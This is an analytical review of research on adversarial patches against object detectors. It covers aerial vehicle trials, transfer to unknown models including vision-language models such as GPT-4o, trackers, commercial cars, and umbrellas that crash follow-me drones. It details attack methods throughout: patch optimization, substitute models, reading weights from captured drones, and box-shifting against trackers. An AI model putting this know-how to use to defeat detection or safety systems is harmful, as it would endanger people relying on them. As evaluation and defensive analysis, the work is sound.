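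The adversarial patch hid vehicles from the detector for images taken from aircraft, lowering recall from 0.62 to 0.01. A random patch of the same size lowered recall to 0.38, so part of the effect came from covering the cars. The detector for satellite images was too inaccurate to show much about whether the patch worked. Its mAP on clean images was 0.05, compared with about 0.22 for the baseline model that the data's publishers released.

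The false boxes appeared because of the loss the researchers chose. Their method, which Lee and Kolter had published in 2019, raises the detector's whole training loss, and making the detector report nonexistent objects is one way to do that. Thys and colleagues had instead lowered the objectness score. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that their patch made little practical sense as a way to hide the Jeep, since false boxes would appear on top of the vehicle. They mounted the patch on the Jeep so they could film it against many backgrounds. The trial is therefore weak evidence about patches designed to hide a vehicle, though the RAND report's verdict is about hiding.

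### Why the effect was lost outdoors

Hartnett and colleagues checked whether they had made a mistake. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches made the satellite detector report many false objects, while a photograph of a white wall did not. The patches also worked when the researchers pasted them into the desert images. But in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several printed patches attached, no false boxes appeared on the patches. The printer was not the main obstacle, since the printed patches worked close up. The researchers suspect that the change of scale, and perhaps the light, made the patches fail.

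Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimeters of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide would be 48 meters wide in the real world, about ten times the length of a car. The printed version was only 1.2 meters wide, less than a third of the length of the Jeep. In the example the researchers show from a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. They had optimized one patch for sizes from half to twice the original, but it worked no better.

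They left out other steps that might have helped. They used EOT only to vary the size of that one patch, so the patterns were not prepared for rotation or changing light. For printability, they only kept the pixel values within the range that an image file allows. They mention no penalty for fine detail, though such a penalty can make patches much more effective. In later digital tests, reported in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) found that their patches lowered the detector's objectness scores by an average of 33% without the penalty and 81% with a moderate one.

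The detectors were also a poor match for the scene. Two were trained on images of cities and suburbs, and training each detector took between one and eight hours of computing. Hartnett and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since many users will adapt an existing model with little computing. Even so, the mismatch makes the results hard to interpret. A detector that labels a Jeep a building was poorly trained to recognize Jeeps, and a patch computed on city images may fail because the surroundings changed. The researchers do not rule out a successful physical attack, and they expect that better methods might change the result.

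The method had no useful effect from 400 feet, even though it had already worked indoors and the attackers had the models' weights, chose the day and supplied the vehicle. An army that printed a patch using a published method and taped it to a truck would probably do no better.

### Printed patches on cars

Other researchers designed patches for the size and position in which the camera would see them. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patches, placed them on or near cars and filmed the cars from above. They describe this as one of the first real-world demonstrations of such an attack in aerial scenes, and report that the patches significantly reduced the detector's performance. They were mainly interested in satellite images, and also studied how light, weather and season affect the attack.

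Woo and Lee give detailed figures for a very similar trial. They trained YOLOv3 to find cars in aerial photographs and, with full access to it, computed patches that lower its highest objectness score. Their loss includes the penalties for unprintable colors and fine detail. One patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 meters, lay on the car's roof. Another design used three strips around the car, each 3.2 meters long and 20 centimeters wide. A camera filmed a side street from about 40 meters up, and a drone filmed a car park from about 60 meters. The footage gave 7,351 frames of gray, white and blue cars in sun and shade, some of them moving.

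Success was measured by dividing the detector's average objectness score for the car in frames with the patch by its average in frames without it. A lower ratio is better for the attacker. In the side street, the ratios for roof patches were between 0.20 and 0.34. The two results for moving cars were 0.29 and 0.34, so movement did not cancel the effect. In the car park, the ratios for roof patches were 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75, depending on the car and the light.

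The ratio measures how much of the detector's average score remains when the car is patched, not how often the detector finds the car. If an unpatched car scores 0.9 on average, a ratio of 0.25 leaves 0.23, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would usually miss the car. A ratio of 0.75 leaves 0.68, and the detector would usually still find it. The same ratio can also result from different patterns of failure. A ratio of 0.5 could come from a patch that hides the car completely in half the frames and has no effect in the others, or from one that halves the score in every frame and might hide the car throughout.

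The strips worked better than the roof patch in image files but worse outdoors, so an evaluator who tested only image files would have warned about the wrong design. When Woo and Lee pasted the patches into images, the strips reduced objectness by 86% and the roof patch by 73%. With real prints in the side street, the strips achieved ratios of only 0.43 and 0.75 and did worse than the roof patch. The researchers think this is because strips on the ground have to be in an exact position relative to the car, which the camera's angle and small placement errors disturb. A roof patch stays in place on the car and remains visible from above.

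Some of the effect may not come from the computed pattern. In tests on image files, the detector's mAP was 56 without a patch, 20 with a random pattern on the roof and 6 with the computed one, so covering the roof with any busy pattern caused most of the fall. The physical tests compared patched cars only with bare ones, so they don't show how well a printed random pattern or an ordinary tarpaulin would have worked. The missing comparison matters because Zhang and colleagues argue that simpler methods often work better.

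Woo and Lee also conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing the patch does not help, though by their own figures that depends on which measure an attacker cares about. Patches computed with simulated weather reduced objectness less, but they lowered mAP more in all six comparisons.

These two trials can't be counted as independent confirmation of each other, because their figures may come from a single set of recordings. Woo and Lee cite Du and colleagues in the caption of their physical results, and both papers use the same scene names, with a gray car in "Side Street" and a blue one in "Car Park". The trials also cover only a few cars and one detector, which dates from 2018. Woo and Lee cite two newer aerial studies. Chen and colleagues (2024) adjust a patch so that its physical appearance stays closer to the digital design, and Li and colleagues (2025) look for background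 patches that are effective and small.

### How many pixels the patch covers

Zhang and colleagues argue that their result would get worse for the attacker in a real operation, where aircraft fly much higher than a small drone. They conclude that patches would plausibly have to be at least the size of football fields, which would rule them out for moving vehicles. Simple geometry allows a check. For a camera looking straight at a flat patch, the number of pixels across the patch is:

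n = N · w / (2 · d · tan(θ/2))

N is the width of the image in pixels, w is the width of the patch, d is the distance and θ is the camera's horizontal field of view. From 30 meters, a lens with a 70-degree view covers 2 · 30 · tan(35°), or 42 meters of ground, so an image 1,920 pixels wide has 46 pixels per meter. The 70-degree lens is an assumed value for a typical small drone, and the 2-degree lens below represents a zoomed-in camera on a larger aircraft.

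| Distance and field of view | Width of ground in the image | Pixels across a 1 m patch | Pixels across a 4.5 m car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m, 70 degrees | 42 m | 46 | 206 |
| 120 m, 70 degrees | 168 m | 11 | 51 |
| 7,600 m, 2 degrees | 265 m | 7 | 33 |
| 250 km, 2 degrees | 8.7 km | 0.2 | 1 |

Between the second and third rows of the table, the distance grows 63 times, but the patch shrinks only from 11 pixels to 7 because the lens is narrower. Altitude alone does not decide whether a patch works. In the last row, at the longest distance Zhang and colleagues consider, both the patch and the car are invisible. Zooming in far enough to detect the car would enlarge the patch by the same factor. In every row, a 1-meter patch covers 22% of the length of a 4.5-meter car.

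This ratio also offers a possible explanation for the football-field size. The RAND team's two patches were 160 and 320 pixels wide, or 48 and 96 meters at the satellite images' 30 centimeters per pixel. An American football field is about 49 meters wide and 91 meters long, so a physical patch built to the same scale would be about that large. Zhang and colleagues attribute the size to the long distances involved, but much of it may come from computing patches that were ten or twenty times longer than the cars beside them. The roof patch in Woo and Lee's trial covered about a quarter of a car's length, and the researchers had optimized it for that position.

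The geometry is also consistent with the Jeep patches' failure. With a 70-degree lens, a 1.2-meter patch would be about 55 pixels wide from 100 feet and 14 from 400 feet. The RAND team had computed it at 160 or 320 pixels, and the one patch that tolerated some change in scale could shrink only to 80. Under the same assumption, the roof patch in Woo and Lee's trial would be about 41 pixels wide from 40 meters and 27 from 60 meters. That is fewer than the Jeep's patch had from 100 feet, yet the roof patch lowered the detector's confidence. Pixel count alone therefore cannot explain the difference between the trials, and the way the researchers computed the patches probably explains a good part of it.

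Distance does impose a limit, though a different one from the football field. The 1.2 by 0.8 meter roof patch covers about 2,100 pixels from 30 meters, and the attacker can set each one separately. It covers about 50 through the 2-degree lens at 7,600 meters. A pattern of 50 colored squares can still change a detector's output, but the attacker has far fewer patterns to choose from, and haze, blur and video compression will remove some of them. Neither the Jeep trial nor the trials with cars tested a patch under those conditions.

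Zhang and colleagues recommend that defenders exploit this limit with a detector that recognizes targets at the smallest possible scale, so that aircraft can stay far away and a patch covers few pixels. For example, if a detector needs only 15 pixels to find a car, a 1.2-meter patch covers about four. The researchers also suggest running separate models on the same image at several sizes, since a patch that fools one may not fool the others. However, an attacker can regain most of the lost pixels by covering the whole vehicle.

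The viewing angle can matter more than the number of pixels. From an aircraft 250 kilometers away and 7,600 meters up, the line of sight is less than 2 degrees from horizontal, so a patch flat on a vehicle's roof is almost edge-on. The camera would show the side of the vehicle instead. An army that does not know where the aircraft will be would have to cover every side, as whole-vehicle camouflage does.

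### Dutch tests in image files

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, studied military uses of patches with the Dutch defense ministry and several universities. In *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) computed patches to hide aircraft from a detector and varied the patches' size, position, number and visibility. They conclude that patches are "a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage activities". An aircraft parked on an airfield suits patches better than a Jeep does because it is large and stays still, and its owner can cover much of its surface.

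But these patches existed only in image files. Du and colleagues point out that nobody had printed them and photographed them from the air, and Digital Trends reported that the Dutch researchers still wanted field tests with a printed patch on real objects. The study therefore belongs at the first of the six levels of evidence. It shows that the pattern can fool the detector if the camera records it faithfully, a condition that was not met in the desert.

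A later TNO study, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), used much more realistic images. They came from real footage of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a self-propelled gun and a pickup truck, each driving in a circle at set distances from visible-light and thermal cameras. The study used footage taken at 1,000 to 4,500 meters, from a database that extends to 5,000.

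Van Lier and colleagues tested a wholly digital attack. They computed one faint pattern, which changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and laid it over every frame. In war, an attacker would need a copy of the detector and access to the camera or its video stream. The researchers consider such an attack generally unlikely because military systems have several layers of security, but the consequences could be severe.

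A pattern computed only on thermal daytime footage from 1,500 meters reduced YOLOv3's mAP, averaged over the other distances, from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength left it at 0.55. At 1,000 meters, the pattern reduced mAP from 0.86 to 0.09. The drop from 0.10 to zero at 4,500 meters means little, because the detector already missed most vehicles at that distance without the pattern. A pattern computed on two of the vehicles also worked on the other seven, and mAP for the T-72 fell from 0.79 to zero.

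These results do not contradict the Jeep trial. The pattern enters the image after the light has passed through the lens, so it covers the same number of pixels whether the tank is one kilometer away or four. A printed patch covers fewer pixels as the vehicle carrying it gets farther away.

Even with this advantage, the pattern's effect depended heavily on the camera and detector the researchers had computed it for. They trained a separate YOLOv3 for each type of footage, so changing the footage also meant changing the detector. The pattern computed for daytime thermal footage reduced mAP by up to 97% on that footage, by 39% on nighttime thermal footage and by 29% on visible-light footage. A pattern computed for visible light reduced mAP by only 7% on daytime thermal footage and 2% on nighttime thermal footage.

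## Does the attacker need to know the target model?

In most of the trials described so far, the researchers had the target model's weights. An enemy would usually have to rely on a substitute model. Results in tests of this approach have ranged from high success rates to no effect.

### Why an attack can transfer

Models trained for the same task often rely on the same features, such as a vehicle's wheels or the straight edge of its roof. Their gradients then point in similar directions, so a change to the input that raises one model's loss also raises the others'.

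The target can be the three-pixel classifier from the first section, which computes 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and labels an image "tank" if the score is positive. It gives the image (0.3, 0.8, 0.4) a score of 0.2. An attacker who doesn't know these weights trains a substitute, and the table shows two possible substitutes. Both correctly label the image "tank" with a score of 0.3, and the attacker alters the image with a step of 0.1.

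| Substitute's formula | Altered image | Substitute's new score | Target's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ | (0.2, 0.9, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ | (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Each attack fools its own substitute by the same margin, but only the one in the top row also fools the target. An attacker who can test only on the substitute cannot tell the two cases apart.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two gradients, gₐ and g_b, agree:

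S = (gₐ · g_b) / (|gₐ| · |g_b|)

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposed. In the example, it is 0.83 for the substitute in the top row and −0.17 for the other.

Models with different architectures can have different gradients. In simulated tests for *SwitchPatch* (2025), a patch computed on the classifier VGG-13 had an overall success rate of 70.9% against VGG-13 itself, 36.5% against the similar VGG-16 and 10.7% against ResNet-50, which has a different design. Patches can also be less effective on tasks they weren't optimized for. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimized for detectors lowered the mAP of five detectors by only 3 to 4.4 points.

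Differences in training data can have a similar effect. Van Lier and colleagues' daytime thermal pattern lost more than half its effect on a detector of the same design trained on nighttime footage. Preprocessing can also spoil an attack. If a system shrinks each frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide before running the detector, a patch 45 pixels wide becomes 15 pixels wide and loses much of the detail that the attacker computed.

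### RAND's knowledge experiment

Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less about the target model. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of photographs only 32 pixels square, in ten classes. The classifier labeled 73% of unaltered images correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of attacker knowledge.

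| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so even the black-box attack left the classifier nearly useless. The researchers also blurred the images used to train the black-box attacker's substitute model, to imitate an enemy with a different camera. Accuracy under attack was then 20%, so the blurring helped the defender very little.

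However, this experiment is weak evidence about printed patches. The attack changed every pixel of an image file, and its target classified tiny pictures, whereas a military detector has to search a large frame. The substitute model may also have been unusually good. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that an attacker can easily train a model very similar to the target. An army that photographs its own tanks from the ground would have much less suitable data for imitating a detector trained on aerial footage. The researchers call the test simplistic and recommend repeating it on models in use.

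### Transfer between detector families

Detectors differ from one another more than the two networks in RAND's test do. YOLO models draw and label boxes around objects in a single pass. Faster R-CNN first picks out regions likely to contain objects and then classifies them. D-DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another.

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) computed clothing patterns to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above a road, and tested patterns made for one detector on other detectors. They counted an attack as successful if the detector failed to draw a sufficiently accurate box around the person.

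| Pattern computed on | Tested on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 4% to 30% |
| YOLO models | D-DETR | 16% to 62% |
| D-DETR | YOLO models | about 74% |

Plain white, gray and random clothing "succeeded" against Faster R-CNN about 6% of the time, so the lowest rate in the table amounts to no transfer. The rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 525, the number of real-world images in another of the team's tests, so they probably come from photographs of printed garments. But they are hard to reconcile with another comparison in the same paper, in which a pattern made for YOLOv2 succeeded against Faster R-CNN 79% of the time.

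Older patterns worked poorly against newer detectors. Small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still detected 92% to 98% of people when tested against six patterns from earlier papers. Huang and colleagues' own pattern lowered this to 64% for YOLOv8 and 67% for YOLOv10, but YOLOv12 still detected 92%. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, Quaranta (2025) also found that published patches had limited effect when he tried to hide drones from YOLO detectors, so he computed new ones with full access to the models.

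Another physical test found poor transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) optimized patches in a physical setting instead of on image files. Patches made against YOLOv3 changed Faster R-CNN's confidence by 0% in one case and 3.9% in another. Those made against Faster R-CNN did much better, changing confidence by an average of 52.4% across the detectors tested.

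Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) came closest to matching a drone's view in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They designed decals for vehicle roofs using full access to two models: the detector RetinaNet and the segmenter SegFormer-B0, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They tested the decals on other models in simulated aerial images. They subtracted the rate for a control of the same size from each success rate to isolate the effect of the computed pattern.

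The decal with printable colors added 12.7 percentage points against SegFormer-B0. It added only 1.7 points against SegFormer-B2, a larger model from the same family, but 59.6 against DeepLabv3, a segmenter of a different design that the researchers had not used. A model's family therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will transfer. No decal added more than 2.6 points against any of four detectors. One of these was RetinaNet, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the poor results against detectors. The researchers detected no transfer with printed decals, but their test could not rule out success rates up to 13.3%, slightly above the 12.1% they had found in simulation.

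Other researchers report much broader transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) claims strong transfer in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that vehicle camouflage lowered average precision by at least 47.1% on detectors the researchers had not used to make it. They tested the camouflage physically only by projecting it onto model vehicles.

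An attacker can improve the odds by computing one pattern against several substitute models. In simulated tests for *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, camouflage computed on a single model lost much of its effect on dissimilar detectors. The researchers used cosine similarity to choose four substitutes with different gradients. Two closely related substitutes worked far worse than two dissimilar ones, and adding a fifth to the chosen four brought almost no improvement. On a 1:18 scale model car, the camouflage succeeded in 66% of cases against the four known detectors and in 71% to 73% against unfamiliar ones, so full access gave the attacker no advantage in this test. However, the test counted an attack as successful if it pushed the detector's confidence below 50%, and a detector with a 30% threshold would still report a car at 45%.

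### Vision-language models

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the rest of the model to process. Developers often reuse a public encoder. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use the same version of CLIP, an encoder published by OpenAI. Anyone who downloads that version has full access to the image encoder in both models.

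Attacks succeed less often when the target's encoder differs from the substitute's. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that must respect price limits, reports 82% success against CLIP and 39% to 52% against three other encoders, but calls this comparison preliminary. Against GPT-4o, whose encoder OpenAI has not released, the attack succeeded 13% or 16% of the time with one substitute, 41% with two and 45% with four.

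*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports success rates of about 67% against both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 using a single substitute model. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the match between the model's caption and the image fell below a threshold, and averaged the success rate over many thresholds. A vague caption could therefore count as a success even if it would not have misled an analyst.

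GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, included newer models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7. They attempted a harder attack, making the model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. They report that their attack transferred better than seven earlier methods, but they also describe black-box attacks on modern models as particularly challenging because the models differ so much internally.

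All of these were digital attacks, so they provide little evidence about printed patches. Shrestha and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing a printed patch when they simulated a roof decal against CLIPSeg, a segmenter built on CLIP that finds whatever a user describes in words. When they asked it for "a car", the decal's success rate was 23.5 points higher than the control's with a generic set of colors and 10.6 points higher with colors measured from a real printer.

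### What a state could learn

An attacking state could start by downloading public models. Most organizations rely on public or commercial data because collecting and labeling their own is expensive, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a paper from the US laboratory Sandia. Many also start from pre-trained models in public repositories. The attacker's downloaded models will not be exact copies of the deployed system, because developers change the weights when they train a model for a new task. They may also compress it to fit on a small onboard computer, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32.

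Stolen training data would help an attacker build a closer substitute. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, attacks made with the data but not the architecture lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 2 points more than attacks made with neither, while attacks made with both lowered it by 8 more. Stealing a model can also expose data. Smith and Ingram describe research that reconstructed recognizable faces from a face-recognition model.

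A captured drone could reveal much more, because a drone that recognizes targets without a radio link has to carry the model on board. If engineers can read the weights from its memory, they can compute white-box attacks against that version. If encryption stops them, they may still be able to run the drone's computer on a bench, feed it pictures and record the outputs. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes how to compute patches from a detector's confidence scores alone, without a substitute model. Engineers would have to find where the system outputs those scores, since a drone may show only a final box or steer toward a target without showing anything.

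An army learns far less by watching a system in use. Suppose a type of drone attacks 60% of the unpainted vehicles it passes and 40% of the painted ones. The army would need to observe roughly 95 passes over unpainted vehicles and 95 over painted ones to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test. Smoke, jamming and operators' choices would add uncertainty, and the enemy might update the model before the army finished counting.

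Some of these possibilities are better supported than others. Researchers have documented the reuse of public encoders and measured its effects on image files. Smith and Ingram also cite real attacks through public repositories, including more than 100 malicious models discovered on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, but those attackers were planting harmful software, not computing patches. The argument about captured drones is inferred from how such equipment works and the one about observation from statistics, with no documented battlefield case here to support either.

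### Does secrecy protect?

Zhang and colleagues argue that each piece of information the enemy lacks about the target model forces it to spend more on collecting data and training substitutes. Without a copy of the detector, an army also cannot know whether the pattern painted on its vehicles works until the drones arrive. The failure of some attacks to transfer between detector families shows that the pattern could easily fail. The RAND team advises the US military to prioritize protecting model parameters and training data.

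However, the team's own figures show only a modest benefit, and the team notes in its report that revealing details gave the attacker a minor advantage. Only a few families of detectors are in wide use, so an enemy can compute a pattern against several at once. Drones also crash or get shot down in enemy territory, where their owner can't recover them.

A defender can replace a stolen model, but this has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues tested splitting the training data three ways, training a separate model on each part and keeping two in reserve. Each model learned from less data, and the black-box attack left them with 10% to 12% accuracy, compared with 18% for one model trained on everything. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way before they reached the model made attacks much less effective, but lowered the model's accuracy by 20%. Either measure could harm the defender more than the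 attack it guards against, especially if printed patches seldom work on the detector even when the enemy has its weights.

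## Does fooling the model defeat the whole system?

An enemy who has a copy of the detector still has to defeat everything that works alongside it. A program called a tracker links detections of a vehicle in successive frames of a drone's video into a path. Other sensors may detect the same vehicle, and a person may check the result.

| Stage | To hide a vehicle, an attack must | To plant a decoy, an attack must |
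|---|---|---|
| Single frame | Push every box on the vehicle below the threshold | Produce one confident false box |
| Tracker | Keep detections too rare to open a track, or stop them long enough for an existing track to lapse | Produce enough consistent false boxes to open a track |
| Other sensors | Fool enough sensors that the rest cannot raise an alert | Fool enough sensors to raise an alert |
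| Human review | Stay out of the footage that people look at | Convince the person who checks the alert |

### One detection in a hundred frames

Zhang and colleagues correctly calculate that a 99% successful attack leaves a 3.3-second gap between detections in video at 30 frames per second. But their conclusion that this is enough to track a vehicle assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated and that the tracker can use isolated detections. They state only the first assumption, in a note.

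Many trackers ignore these, because detectors also produce isolated false boxes. Suppose a tracker opens a track only after 3 detections within 10 frames. If the detector finds the vehicle in each frame with probability p, the chance that a given window of 10 frames contains at least 3 detections is:

P = 1 − Σ_{k=0}^{2} C(10, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^{10−k}

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 10. The sum is the probability that a window has 0, 1 or 2 detections, so subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that the window opens a track.

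| Share of frames in which the attack works | Average time between detections | Chance of at least 3 detections in 10 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.3 s | 0.01% |
| 95% | 0.67 s | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.33 s | 7% |
| 80% | 0.17 s | 32% |
| 50% | 0.07 s | 95% |

Against a 99% attack, a tracker that applied this rule at every frame would open a track about once every 15 minutes, so a vehicle that crossed the drone's view in a minute would probably escape. RAND's argument therefore does not hold for this tracker at the success rate RAND chose, but it does hold at the lower rates measured outdoors. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues filmed from a moving car fooled a classifier in at most 87.5% of frames. At that rate, a hiding attack would leave a 12% chance of a track in each window, and the tracker would usually open one within a few seconds.

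Failures in real video also tend to cluster. Neighboring frames show the vehicle from almost the same angle and distance, so a pattern that fails in one will probably fail in the next. Suppose the 1% of failures arrive as a single burst of 30 frames in every 3,000, because the drone passes through one bad angle. The vehicle then stays hidden for 99 seconds at a time instead of 3.3, but each burst gives the system a full second of steady detections, which would open a track under almost any rule. Clustering therefore helps a vehicle that only has to cross a road unseen, but makes a track more likely if a drone watches the vehicle for ten minutes.

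In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed altered stop signs and filmed them from the road. For one of these signs, the misses by the object detector YOLOv3 clustered at longer distances. It found the sign in only 38% of frames filmed from 20 to 25 meters away, but in every frame filmed from 5 to 15 meters.

### What a tracker remembers

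*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes typical tracker settings for a self-driving car with a camera running at 30 frames per second. The tracker opens a track after detecting an object steadily for 6 frames and deletes it after 60 frames without a matching detection. While the track is open, a Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the object's position and velocity and uses it to predict where the object should be. The tracker accepts a new detection box if it overlaps enough with the prediction.

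With these settings, an attack is much more likely to work if it starts before the tracker has found the vehicle. If frames are independent and an attack works in 80% of them, the tracker would need about 11 minutes on average to get six detections in a row, so even a mediocre pattern could keep a track from opening. A vehicle that already has a track must disappear for 60 frames in a row. On the same assumption, the track would last about 3 seconds on average against a 99% attack and about 3 minutes against a 90% attack. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack aimed only at hiding an object needs a success rate above 98% to affect the tracker, which no attack had reached at the time.

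This tracker would also have trouble with RAND's isolated detections. The gaps between them average 3.3 seconds, which is longer than the tracker's 2-second memory, and a vehicle moving at 10 meters per second covers 33 meters in an average gap. A designer could lengthen the memory or let the tracker use boxes that fall below the confidence threshold. Both changes would make vehicles harder to hide but would also let through more false tracks.

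Jia and colleagues found that moving the box works much better than removing it. Their attack erases the correct box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the same object and calculates that the object is moving sideways, so its next prediction is in the wrong place. When the correct box returns, it may no longer overlap with the prediction. The tracker then treats it as a new object and opens a track for it only after 6 frames, while the false track can continue for 2 seconds. The attack needed 2 to 3 consecutive frames on average. With 3 frames, it succeeded almost every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the object.

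This was a digital test on 20 driving clips, and the researchers computed a new patch for each attacked frame. A printed patch cannot change between frames, so an army would find it much harder to cause the same sequence of errors with one.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Wang and colleagues fed their measured detection rates into a driving simulator to test whether detection errors change what a car does. The simulated car had a Kalman-filter tracker, a route planner from the Chinese company Baidu and standard speed and steering controls. They ran each attack ten times at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. No attack made the car run a stop sign, because the tracker always picked up the sign while the car still had room to brake, which takes about 15 meters at 30 miles per hour.

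The most effective attack had a success rate of 71% against the detector alone, but this figure is misleading. It is the average share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the sign across nine distance bands, and YOLOv2 never detected even an ordinary sign beyond 20 meters. By the same measure, it missed the ordinary sign 66% of the time. The attack raised the miss rate by only about five percentage points, so its failure in the simulator is weaker evidence about trackers than it seems.

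The simulator also dropped detections at random within each distance band, which breaks up the long runs of misses that are hardest for a tracker to handle. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and how large a sign appears as the car approaches. They report that this raised the violation rate by about 70%, presumably percentage points, since the earlier attacks had caused no violations. A tracker therefore protects much less against an attacker who has planned for it.

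### Four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), who include some of the same researchers, tested four recent commercial car models from top-selling brands in the US. They reproduced three published hiding attacks, generated each using two public detectors, and drove the cars toward altered stop signs and speed-limit signs on a rooftop car park.

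Of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, 28 failed in all three runs and 2 succeeded in all three, both involving stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' designers tested transfer to other models. By contrast, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving conditions. One of the three reproduced attacks had also fooled a commercial car in its designers' own test but failed on all four cars here, so success against one product evidently does not reliably predict success against another.

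Three of the four cars remembered signs by location. The researchers showed a car a sign for one second, took it away, waited a minute and drove on. The car still responded as if the sign were there, and forgot it only after passing the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, while a false sign has to work only once. If the attack has the same chance f of working in each interval, the success rates are:

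hiding = f^m
false sign = 1 − (1 − f)^m
m = d / (v · t)

Here d is the distance over which the car can see the sign, v is its speed, and t is the time it needs to memorize a sign, so m is the number of chances the car gets. If f is 50% and m is 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to one team's attacks and estimated average success rates of 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for a false one, across six detectors that the attacker did not know. They calculated these rates from measured frames, and the four cars were tested only against hiding attacks.

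Poor transfer to the cars' unknown models probably explains more of the attacks' failures than memory does, although Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason. In their tests, the one car without this memory resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the only car that any pattern fooled had it.

The cars also drove at only 5 miles per hour for safety, which gave their detectors far more time to find a sign than they would have in normal traffic. If a car can detect a sign from 30 meters away and needs one second to memorize it, it gets about 13 chances at 5 miles per hour and about 2 at 30. An attack that works 90% of the time in each one-second interval would then hide the sign in 24% of approaches at 5 miles per hour and 79% at 30.

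### Drones that follow an umbrella

The attacker did much better in another study of finished products. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025; presented in 2026) attacked consumer drones that follow a person. The user selects the person on a screen, and the drone's tracker draws a box around that person in every later frame. Many such drones judge distance from the size of the box. If the box shrinks, the drone moves forward until the box returns to its original size.

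The person being followed opens an umbrella printed with a computed pattern, and the tracker draws its box around a small part of the pattern. The drone then flies closer until the box returns to its original size. An object's apparent height is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the new box is a fraction r of the person's height, the drone moves to r times its original distance. With r = 0.5, a drone that was following from 12 meters approaches to 6 meters.

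Xie and colleagues flew each of three commercial drones ten times, without access to the drones' models. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 meters away and came within 9 meters, the range of a net gun, in 6 flights and within 6 meters in 3, but it never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which are much lighter and follow from about 2 meters, crashed in 6 and 8 of their flights, respectively. The researchers also caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun, and a recording of its controller's screen showed the tracking box locking onto a small part of the umbrella.

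Only one of the umbrellas fooled the three drones, and its pattern resembled a standing person, so it is unclear how much the computation contributed. In digital tests against the tracker the researchers had computed it for, this pattern scored 42% on their measure of how far the box shrank. A photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella scored 46%, although photographs did much worse when the person or the place changed. The main results for the three drones include no comparison with a printed photograph or a plain umbrella. A crude picture of a small person might have worked on some flights too.

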